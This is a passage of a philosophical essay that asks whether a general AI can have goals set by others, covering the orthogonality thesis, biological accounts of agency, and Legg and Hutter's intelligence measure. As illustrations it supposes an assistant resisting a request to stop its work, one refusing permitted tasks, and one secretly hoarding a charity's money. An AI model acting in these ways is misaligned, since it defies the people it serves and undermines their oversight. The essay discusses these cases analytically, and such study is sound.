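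Häggström is less convincing about agents that do change their goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paper-clip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, by some deeper measure of value, and switch. Häggström answered that such an AI's final goal would all along have been to make paper clips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paper clips. He could say the same of any agent that changed its final goal, so no example could count against him. He admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the dispute.

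He also admits that his case would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

### Moral insight without moral motives

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines whether greater intelligence brings moral insight and whether that insight would make any difference. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral insight might be hard to separate, because the ability to respond to morally relevant features of a situation develops together with the ability to respond to other features. Studies of cognitive deficits in psychopaths offer some support for this hypothesis. If Railton is right, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral abilities without damaging its other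 abilities.

Dung replies that a superintelligence might give the best possible answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting nothing but paper clips. To refute the orthogonality thesis, he says, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton's hypothesis could show this only if learning to solve problems required an agent to care about what is right as well as recognise it.

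Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 41% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are true and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems that it would have to be motivated to act on them.

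Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. He imagines professors of moral philosophy who correctly describe how to behave but feel no motivation to behave that way. A strict internalist would deny that these professors are making genuine moral judgements, but not that such people can exist. Likewise, an AI might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paper clips. Dung does not find it comforting that the internalist could deny the AI meant what it said.

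Totschnig's argument about validity is open to the same reply. He could say that an AI that pursued its goal despite seeing no justification for it had not really grasped what a goal is, but that would be a decision about how to use the word "grasped". The AI would still be making paper clips, and it might still be better than any human at science, business and war.

### What Totschnig's defenders can answer

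Totschnig's defenders can reply that the agent in the finality argument judges everything by a single final goal, unlike the AI systems that people actually build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the many values implicit in human texts cannot be reduced to a single utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. If an AI learns its values from such texts, it may have no single goal by which to judge a change in the others. The best AI systems may therefore have the kind of untidy mind that Totschnig's opponents blamed when they dismissed changes of heart in human beings.

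Some of those opponents now agree that an AI's goals will change. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* predicts that an AI will have tangled goals and strange ways of adjusting them, and that a small difference in its early thoughts could greatly affect what it ends up wanting. It denies only that people would like the changes. According to a companion page, *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an AI will correct whatever it already regards as a flaw, but it may not regard indifference to human welfare as one. The two sides still disagree about whether better understanding would push an AI's goals in any particular direction.

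A defender can also question the line between reinterpreting a goal and choosing one. Petersen addresses a problem that Deutsch also faced. Any standard for criticising a final goal seems to be the real final goal, but a change made without a standard would be arbitrary. Petersen answers with specificationism, the view that much of our reasoning about what to do consists in working out what a vague aim amounts to. When Dickens's miser Scrooge learns to value warmth and company above money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that deciding what it consists in is hardly different from choosing what to live for. On this view, Scrooge's standard is how well his beliefs and aims fit together, which Petersen thinks is too formal to count as a further goal.

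This is probably the best answer for Totschnig's side, and it works well for goals such as serving humanity, but much less well for precise goals. Coherence between beliefs and aims also rules out very little, since, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out, a perfectly coherent Caligula might seek to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes that an AI working out what its goal meant would consider why its makers wanted that goal, and then what everyone else wanted. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

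If Petersen's hope is right, reflection would bring an AI closer to its makers' purposes, whereas Totschnig expects it to put the AI beyond their control. Häggström, crediting the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such paths can end almost anywhere, and if the "Tall Order" is true, they all end at the goal that morality prescribes. There might instead be only a few end points, in which case engineers could try to start an AI on a path that leads to a good one.

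The case is easier to defend if it claims less than Totschnig sometimes does. Much of his article argues only that a general AI "may very well" change its final goal, and the finality argument doesn't rule that out. But he also writes that we "can be sure" a general AI will not pursue just any goal we give it, and that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded. To support these stronger claims, he would have to show that an agent loses its motive to pursue a goal once it sees that the goal lacks justification. Misbehaviour by current systems would not prove his point either. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites him and says that recent evidence makes it very possible for an AI to change its own goals, but an AI that defies its developers may instead be pursuing a goal it has had since training.

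Even the stronger claim would only partly support the argument that an aligned AGI is a contradiction in terms. If a general AI would replace its installed goal, as Totschnig expects, then installing a goal does not make the system less general, though its makers cannot count on that goal to last.

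## The case that only living things have goals of their own

Deutsch and Totschnig both assume that a computer program could have goals of its own, but some theorists of biology deny it. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that a general intelligence must choose its own goals, that choosing goals requires wants and needs, and that only living things have these. If they are right, no program running on today's kind of computer will ever be a general intelligence, however much freedom its makers give it.

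### From goals to needs

Roli and colleagues take their definition of general intelligence from Herbert Roitblat, who lists seven abilities, including reasoning, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity, and defining and adjusting one's own goals. They think engineers have made impressive progress with reasoning and learning, but not with common sense, ambiguity or goals. In the real world, a system meets far more information than it can use, and it has to work out which tasks are worthwhile and what would count as success. Roli and colleagues consider it obvious that a truly general AI would do this without human help. In their view, it would therefore have to know what it wants, and so be capable of wanting something. They argue for this starting point only briefly, even though many intelligent people let a hospital or an army decide which tasks are worthwhile.

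Proponents of this view argue that an agent can want something only if it has needs, and that needs come from the way living things maintain themselves. A cell contains enzymes, which speed up the chemical reactions that make the cell's parts, including more enzymes. The reactions also produce the membrane, which keeps conditions inside the cell right for the reactions. Autopoiesis is this ability of a system to produce and maintain itself. An autopoietic system needs energy and materials because it falls apart without them. If it can also regulate what crosses its boundary and respond to its surroundings, some things are good or bad for it.

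On this account, a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is selecting an action to serve its goal of staying alive. Roli and colleagues call this a choice, though they don't think such a choice requires awareness or even a nervous system.

An AI agent, by contrast, turns inputs into outputs by following an algorithm. Roli and colleagues say that the inputs entirely determine the outputs, so nothing the system does originates within it. That is wrong about most modern systems, because two language models with different training will answer the same question differently. Their claim that nothing is at stake for the program is more plausible. The malaria assistant will not starve if the vaccine project fails, and the charity could switch it off for a year and restart it undamaged.

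### The uses of an engine block

To show that this matters for intelligence, Roli and colleagues use the idea of affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. Affordances depend on the agent as well as the object, since a step that a child can climb may be an obstacle to someone in a wheelchair.

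Roli and colleagues think that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances. Someone with a leaking ceiling might plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag, held in place with duct tape, though nobody made these things for mending ceilings. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts.

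They argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, though they don't claim that there are infinitely many. An object's uses depend on what agents want and can do, both of which keep changing, and each new use can create further goals and opportunities. Nobody can deduce one use from another either. Knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper doesn't help you work out whether its corners suit it to some other use.

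A program, by contrast, works within what Roli and colleagues call its ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that its code and data can represent. They compare this to a world of LEGO bricks. The bricks can form an enormous number of structures, but they fit together only in the ways their makers intended. A child with sticky tape and a knife can ignore those rules. A planning program could work out that an engine block will open a coconut if it already had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say that the program would not then have discovered anything new.

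They don't think a body would help. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into an engine block and register that it was hard and sharp, but it would not know that these were the properties it needed. If the solution took several steps, the robot would have no way to tell after each one that it was getting closer, so it could succeed only by luck.

Like Deutsch, Roli and colleagues think that Bayesian updating cannot supply new ideas. Deutsch concludes that researchers need a different kind of program, whereas Roli and colleagues conclude that no program would be sufficient.

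### Large worlds and small ones

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies the argument to large language models and describes differences between organisms and algorithms. An organism makes itself and therefore has goals of its own, while a language model has an objective that other people gave it, even if that objective is as broad as completing any text. An organism is also embodied in a way that software is not. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, by contrast, the enzymes that read the genes are themselves made by reading genes, and they work only after folding into shape in the cell's chemistry.

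Jaeger's other distinction, which he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, is between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, aim and set of permitted moves. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an agent has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger holds that algorithms always operate in small worlds, however much data their makers supply.

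*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) develops this into an argument that cognition is not computation. "Relevance realization" is the ability to pick out what matters in a situation. A program searching for the relevant features of a problem needs limits on where to look. Choosing those limits is another search problem, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end. Organisms do find what is relevant, so the paper concludes that they must do it by some means other than computation.

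They accept that this commits them to rejecting the physical Church–Turing conjecture, which holds that computation can capture every process in nature. They say that living things are a counterexample. Deutsch himself proposed a strong form of the conjecture. It gives a reason to think AGI is possible, because a brain is a physical system and a computer could therefore do what it does. So two of the best-known arguments that general intelligence requires self-chosen goals lead to opposite conclusions about whether a computer could ever have it.

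In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject AGI without claiming that brains break the conjecture. They call the conjecture unproven, but argue that it would not help engineers build an AGI even if it were true. To simulate a brain, engineers would need the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and nobody can obtain these. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but nobody is trying to build one that way. Landgrebe and Smith add that a system trained on past data has no guarantee of coping with a changing world, but people also learn from the past and have no such guarantee.

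The regress argument of Jaeger and colleagues has a similar weakness. They describe a bacterium's responses as "evolved automatisms", the result of trial and error over countless generations. The bacterium doesn't have to work out that sugar is relevant, because it descends from bacteria that swam towards sugar. Evolution has stopped the regress. Training could do the same for a program by disposing it, before it meets any particular case, to notice some features of a problem and ignore others. Jaeger and colleagues object that programmers then supply the frame, if only indirectly. But the bacterium didn't supply its own frame either. The remaining difference is that programmers have purposes and evolution doesn't, which doesn't affect what a computation can do.

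### Finding a use that is on no list

If nobody can list every use of an object, a program that only looks up uses in a list will miss some. This doesn't show that every program is limited to a list, or that people would find the uses such a program misses.

If the power failed and the malaria assistant had to separate blood samples without its electric centrifuge, it might suggest the salad spinner in the staff kitchen. It could work this out from knowing that spinning pushes denser material outwards and that a salad spinner spins, without needing an entry that says salad spinners separate blood. It could then ask a technician to try it.

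Roli and colleagues would say that the idea was already implicit in the assistant's ontology. They write that even in deep learning, where a program finds patterns in data that nobody had described to it, the ontology is still "implicitly given" by the algorithm and the training. They say the same about Avida, a simulation whose digital creatures evolve to exploit new sources of food, because the programmers had made those things potential food from the start. But if every idea that someone could derive from general knowledge was already there, then a technician who thinks of the salad spinner hasn't discovered anything either. And if nothing a program finds can count as new, the claim that programs never find new uses doesn't predict that they will fail at any particular task.

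The claim that algorithms work only by deduction has the same problem. Each step of a weather simulation follows from the previous one by arithmetic, yet the forecast is a guess about tomorrow and may be wrong. Similarly, a computer can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a conjecture that doesn't follow from the information it has.

The coconut-opening robot raises a more practical difficulty, since some solutions give no sign of progress until the last step. People find such problems hard too. But the robot has more to guide it than Roli and colleagues suggest, because it has a goal. Jaeger and colleagues say that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. A goal that came from somebody else can also make things relevant. The salad spinner is relevant to the assistant because the assistant needs to separate blood, regardless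 of who first wanted a vaccine.

Roli and colleagues compare their argument to the mathematician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They grant that one can always extend a formal model to include behaviour it left out, although this process would never end. A program that kept learning could extend its own model of the world in much the same way and, like people, would never finish.

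Researchers have built programs that look for unlisted uses. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a review of research on giving machines common sense, describes an algorithm that ranked ordinary tools, household objects and stones by how well each would serve for chopping wood, shovelling dirt or painting a wall. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests how well language models can repurpose objects, using a database of 4,000 items and more than 150,000 notes on what their parts could do. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the gains soon levelled off, and models that were good at general reasoning were not reliably good at this. These results might lend some support to Roli and colleagues, but they argue that the task is impossible for an algorithm, and the results show only that it was difficult for the models of May 2026. The test also relies on a list of possible uses, and they say such a list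 can't capture real invention.

They make a more definite claim about mathematics, that discovery depends on flashes of insight no algorithm could have. This is hard to maintain now that AI systems have solved famous open problems.

### Purposes that do not depend on biology

The philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that organisms have something current AI lacks, but he doesn't think only living things can have it. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) summarises the conclusions of a paper he published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026. He concludes that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that AI agents currently act for purposes others have imposed on them, while organisms have purposes of their own.

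Shea says that current systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want. If the malaria assistant began secretly hoarding the charity's money, it would be misaligned, but on his view the misalignment alone would not make hoarding a purpose of its own.

Roli and colleagues also allow that an artificial system might one day have goals, but they think engineers would have to give up algorithms and use something like living cells. Jaeger predicts that if AGI is ever created, it will come from a biological laboratory. He accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis, as computer scientists have known since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing patterns, but he expects any such imitation to be incomplete. Shea, by contrast, says the source of an agent's own purposes is "not organocentric". He thinks AI systems could develop purposes of their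 own and sees "tiny hints" of this already, but he also thinks people could avoid this and keep building more powerful AI as a tool.

This last suggestion assumes that an AI can become more capable without acquiring purposes of its own. In an earlier essay, *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at a unified purpose. Engineers would have to provide these abilities through design or training, and they could presumably provide the purpose as well. The malaria assistant might then be a highly accomplished agent that served only someone else's purpose.

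### Does the source of a purpose affect competence?

Bacteria show that something can have goals of its own without having general intelligence. A bacterium makes and maintains itself and acts to stay alive, but it can do little else. Hossaini makes a similar point about machines in *Modelling the Threat from AI*. He thinks biological-style agency could emerge in digital systems that are not especially intelligent, and that this is a more plausible danger than superintelligence.

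Roli and colleagues have to show that broad competence also depends on having goals of one's own. Without their argument about affordances, they have only Roitblat's definition, which doesn't identify a task that a system would do badly if its goals came from someone else.

The philosopher Tom Cochrane gives a different reason to care where a goal comes from. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), he argues that an AI's subgoals mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who use it. In football, running past a defender has a point only because the player is trying to score, and scoring has a point only because people want to play football. He thinks living things can generate their own goals because their minds develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. This may well explain why the malaria assistant's work matters to anybody, but the vaccine will protect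 a child just as well even if the assistant never cared about it.

The biologists have a better argument. An organism's goals, abilities and opportunities keep changing one another, so an animal that learns a new skill may find something new to want, and pursuing it may teach the animal more. A system with a fixed goal would ignore many of these openings. But the advantage comes from being able to change goals, so an animal limited to one goal would not have it. Changing goals does not require being alive, and a program whose goals changed with experience might benefit in the same way.

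Staying alive is also an odd example of a self-chosen goal. Jaeger is right that organisms pursue it without being told to, but they inherited it from ancestors that survived and didn't choose it. A goal can therefore belong to an organism, in the biologists' sense, without the organism having set it. But the argument that an aligned AGI is a contradiction is about minds that choose their final goals, and a bacterium can't consider survival and choose another goal instead. People sometimes do, and a theory that starts from the need to survive has to explain how they gained that ability.

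Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell a very good imitation of agency from the real thing. They concede that their argument would then be one that "may be of no practical importance". They reply that their theory explains more about living things than its rivals do, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a reason for biologists to like the theory, but it doesn't give the charity grounds to expect that an assistant made of living cells would find a vaccine any sooner than one made of silicon.

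### What the argument would rule out

If Roli and colleagues are right, AGI by computation is impossible whether or not anyone tries to align it. A program left free to choose its objectives, as Deutsch recommends, would fall as far short as one whose makers had fixed its goals, because both are algorithms. Their argument therefore can't be used to show that alignment in particular is incompatible with generality.

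Roli and colleagues draw the reassuring conclusion that "no machine will want to replace us". They accept that AI can still do harm. That harm could be very large, since a machine that turned the planet into paper clips would be just as dangerous if it didn't really want paper clips.

They do comment on alignment when they consider what might come after algorithms, such as robots built from living cells. They write that an AGI that could choose its own goals would "by definition" not be aligned with our interests, and that people might be unable to control it. That follows only if being aligned means having goals that somebody else chose. But the parasitologist the assistant recruited chose her own career, and she may still want a malaria vaccine as much as the charity does.

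## The opposing case that generality is the range of goals a system can pursue

Deutsch and the biologists think a general mind must have some say in what it works towards. But many AI researchers judge a system's generality by how many different goals it could achieve, and leave the choice of goals to other people. On this view, the malaria assistant is general if the charity could have asked it to design a bridge or draft a tax law instead and got equally good work.

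### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the most precise version of this view. They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that many involve succeeding at something, without specifying what. Robert Sternberg, for instance, defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is more intelligent the better it can achieve goals across many different environments.

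To turn this into mathematics, they had to decide how an agent would find out its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude anything that can't follow language, such as a dog. They settled on a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that the environment sends the agent at each step. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible and has to learn what earns it.

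In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. The rules determine what counts as success, so a player who prefers tails gets no extra credit for seeing them.

Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

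Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

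The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

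Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Different weights could change which of two agents scored higher, but the goals would still come from outside the agents.

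AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over every computable environment that fits its experience so far, with more weight on simpler environments. No program can calculate K in every case, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a way to estimate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

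AIXI does not evaluate whether its reward is worth having. Müller and Cannon note that such systems cannot revise what they are rewarded for. If Legg and Hutter have defined general intelligence correctly, the most intelligent agent possible has a final goal that it didn't choose and can't change.

### Whether the formula assumes the answer

Deutsch could object that Legg and Hutter were bound to find that an agent doesn't need to choose its goals, because they put the source of reward outside the agent. They acknowledge that this arrangement is artificial. When a person touches something hot, the pain that makes the experience bad occurs inside the person, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. But a perfect agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

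The reward is kept outside the agent for a good reason. If agents were scored on achieving goals they chose themselves, one that chose to count to ten would outscore one that tried to cure malaria and failed. A fair test of goal-setting would also have to score the goals, and there is no agreed standard for doing that. Because the formula leaves goal-setting out, it can't show that goal-setting is unnecessary for general intelligence. But anyone who wants to include it has to explain how to tell good goal-setting from bad.

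The formula could still capture some benefits of choosing goals. Legg and Hutter say they care about properties such as creativity and free will only if these affect performance. An agent that collected more reward by setting itself practice goals, for example, would score higher. But those goals would be instrumental, since the agent would be using them to get a reward that somebody else had defined.

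### Giving the agent a goal as an input

A more recent approach does not use reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent as a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be to reach a certain state, to reach several states in order, or to achieve any one of several alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either fix a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

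They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices contain information about the probabilities of different events. With enough well-designed choices, the observer can work out those probabilities from the agent's behaviour alone.

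Suppose an action leads to a certain result with probability P. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, the error in the observer's estimate of P is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the observer can estimate a true probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

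The theorem shows that a system can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without knowing a lot about how its world works, whether it chose the tasks or somebody else did. So a system that takes its goals from others isn't necessarily doing something shallow, such as looking up answers.

### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

The orthogonality thesis supports the same view of generality, since it separates what an agent can do from what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims only that almost any level of intelligence can "in principle" be paired with almost any final goal. He admits that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

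Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which he distinguishes from full rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom adds that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be highly intelligent in the instrumental sense and lack the ability to understand them.

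This makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful against Deutsch. If the ability to judge final goals isn't part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it, Deutsch can reply that it is part of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon make a similar point by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while the general keeps rethinking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think calling both of them problem-solvers misses something. But the general is still trying to win a war that her government may have started. She can think more broadly than the soldier because she has a broader goal, whether or not she chose it.

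Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He suggests that people try out different life goals because they don't clearly know what they want, whereas a machine that sticks to one goal is steadfast. His explanation may be true of some people, but it assumes that they already have a final goal and haven't found it yet.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

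Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. Engineers can turn any measurable goal into a reward that AIXI will pursue. AIXI is impossible to build, but he imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources designing a smaller one that could run in our universe. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent agent could have a particular goal must explain why even this designer would fail to make one that has it.

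He then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it a huge range of goals. Humans already include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and engineers could presumably copy the goals of any of them. They could also combine a capable planner with a simple component that penalizes the planner for failing to advance some other goal.

His last step concerns superhuman AI. If all such systems ended up with the same few goals, they would have to do so even when their designers knew about the problem and tried to prevent it. Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. A human-level AI with any goal could consult the Oracle and choose the action that best served its goal. Together, the two would form a superintelligence with that goal.

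The Oracle argument is persuasive because predicting an action's effects doesn't seem to require wanting them. But it assumes that people can build a superintelligence that reliably answers other people's questions, which is close to what Deutsch denies. He would say that an Oracle free to think well enough to answer such questions might choose to work on something else.

The orthogonality thesis also concerns which goals an agent can have, not how it got them. An agent that freely chose to make paper clips would fit the thesis as well as one built to make them. Armstrong's last two steps are more relevant to alignment than his first because in them somebody deliberately gives the AI its goal.

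### Work on command

*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) goes further and defines the generality of a system's intelligence as the degree to which it can do "work on command", which means switching immediately to a new task when instructed, using whatever it already knows. In the paper's example, a factory system assembling one product, widget X, is told to stop and start assembling Y. The system has a specification of Y, most of its old tools, a few new ones, and a list of defects to avoid.

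They say they see AI "as tool" and not "as organism". Like Deutsch, they draw on Popper, and they want a system that can test its hypotheses in thought before acting on them. But Deutsch wants a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application, while they want a system that changes tasks when told to. They doubted that deep learning could produce such a system, because training fixes a network's weights before anyone uses it. Three years later, Richens and colleagues wrote that language models can perform new tasks with minimal supervision.

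Defining generality this way risks confusing what a system can do with what it is willing to do. Suppose two agents are equally skilled at ten kinds of task, and each succeeds at 90% of the tasks it attempts. One attempts every task it is given, while the other attempts only 60% and refuses the rest for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Given 100 tasks, the first agent completes 90 and the second completes 54, although they are equally able.

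Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By this standard, the two agents have the same capabilities and differ only in disposition. An employer has good reason to prefer the willing agent, but that agent isn't more general. Legg and Hutter's formula would still score it higher if refusing a task earned no reward, because the formula counts the reward an agent collects, not what it could have collected.

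In this example, dividing successes by attempts corrects for the refusals, giving 54 out of 60, or 0.9. But suppose the choosy agent always turned down four of the ten kinds of task. With equal numbers of each kind, its overall rate would still be 0.54, but nobody could tell from its record whether it was able to do the four kinds it refused.

### When nobody has asked for anything

Suppose the client then goes on holiday without leaving any instructions. The willing agent does nothing, while the choosy agent starts cataloguing the local beetles. If generality is the range of goals a system can pursue, the willing agent's inactivity does not show that it lacks generality.

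On Harding and Sharadin's account, an AI doesn't lose capabilities while it waits for a goal, just as a plumber doesn't become less skilled while waiting for a call. Legg and Hutter's formula wouldn't separate this AI from one that chooses its own goals either, because an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does adds zero to every agent's score.

But noticing what needs doing may be an eleventh ability, which the ten tasks didn't test. The client could test it by telling the willing agent to find something useful to do and do it. If the willing agent does this as well as the choosy one, it already had the ability and only lacked an instruction. If it can't think of anything, or picks something useless, it lacks an ability that matters in many kinds of work, and the competence reading gains some support.

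Much of what people call initiative could be tested this way. A client could give a standing instruction to look for problems and fix them, and the willing agent would then work during the next holiday. But the client can't commission a project that the agent adopts only for its own sake. If the client told the willing agent to follow its interests and it studied beetles, it would still be doing so because it had been told to. That would make the agent less general on the definitional reading, but on the competence reading it would be less general only if it did some task worse as a result.

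*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, which accepts a goal and pursues it efficiently, from wisdom, which includes asking if the goal is worth pursuing. It describes AGI, on most working definitions, as a claim about capability, not goals. On this view, the willing agent, which never questions the goals it is given, might be fully general but unwise. This takes Deutsch's concern seriously without making it part of the meaning of generality, although *Architectural Wisdom* admits that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence.

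### One final goal and many lower ones

The willing agent may have only one final goal, to carry out requests, but this hardly limits what it does. Legg and Hutter compare such an agent to an animal that learns tricks for food. In a narrow sense the animal always wants food, but its trainer can get it to pursue all sorts of goals by changing what earns a treat. An agent that can do ten kinds of task can carry out 100,000 different sequences of five tasks, and a request can also leave it to decide what the tasks should be. If the charity asked the malaria assistant to choose next year's research and carry it out, the assistant would have to compare projects, adopt one, and perhaps abandon it partway through.

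Armstrong illustrates the same idea with a person who has a gun to their head. The person's final goal is to avoid being shot, but their instrumental goals can be almost anything the gunman demands. Similarly, people who want a salary walk dogs, solve equations and write emotional press releases they don't agree with. Armstrong points out that human instrumental goals seem far more varied than human final goals.

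Armstrong also says that forcing a person to pursue a goal at gunpoint doesn't change their intelligence or ability. This contradicts Deutsch's prediction that a forced purpose damages creativity. Armstrong offers no evidence for his claim, and hostages probably are less creative than usual. But fear may explain that better than the source of the goal does, and an AI that wanted to carry out requests wouldn't need to be threatened.

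The argument that one goal allows unlimited variety assumes that the lower goals stay subordinate to it. Armstrong mentions in passing that they might not. People who work under pressure can come to share the goals of those who control them, as some hostages do. An assistant that had worked on a vaccine for years might similarly come to want the vaccine for its own sake and resist a request to stop. It would then have a new final goal and might be less willing to take on other work.

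### Possible minds and trained ones

All this shows at most that a system could be highly capable and take its goals from others, not that training will produce one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often confuse these two kinds of claim. Bostrom and Armstrong argue that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but readers sometimes take them to have shown that the two are statistically unrelated, so that knowing how intelligent an AI is would tell us nothing about its goals. The post claims that arguments about what is possible have almost no bearing on what is likely.

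*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that decision theorists simply assume an agent's knowledge is independent of its values. In animals, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good account of how animal intelligence developed, but engineers don't have to repeat the process. Even if they did, an AI whose knowledge was shaped by certain values wouldn't necessarily have chosen them.

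Bostrom and Armstrong claim less than some of their readers do. Armstrong says that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For designers, he says, his thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives much the same warning about trained systems.

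An example only has to be possible to refute the claim that an aligned AGI is impossible, provided both sides agree on what "general" means. But a thought experiment about AIXI can't refute a prediction that trained systems will in practice abandon their installed goals.

A connection between intelligence and goals would not necessarily be bad news for alignment either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that goals compatible with human welfare might be about as easy to build into an AI as any others. Since the vast majority of developers want such goals, most general AIs would then have them.

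## What Kant meant by setting ends and giving oneself a law

Immanuel Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that rational nature differs from the rest of nature in that it sets itself an end. People who think a general AI must be autonomous often borrow his vocabulary. But Kant described two capacities, setting oneself an end and giving oneself a law, and an AI with only one of them would be very different from an AI with both.

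Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the standard German edition, so the remark about rational nature, cited as 4:437, is on page 437 of volume 4.

### Any end, and a law for everyone

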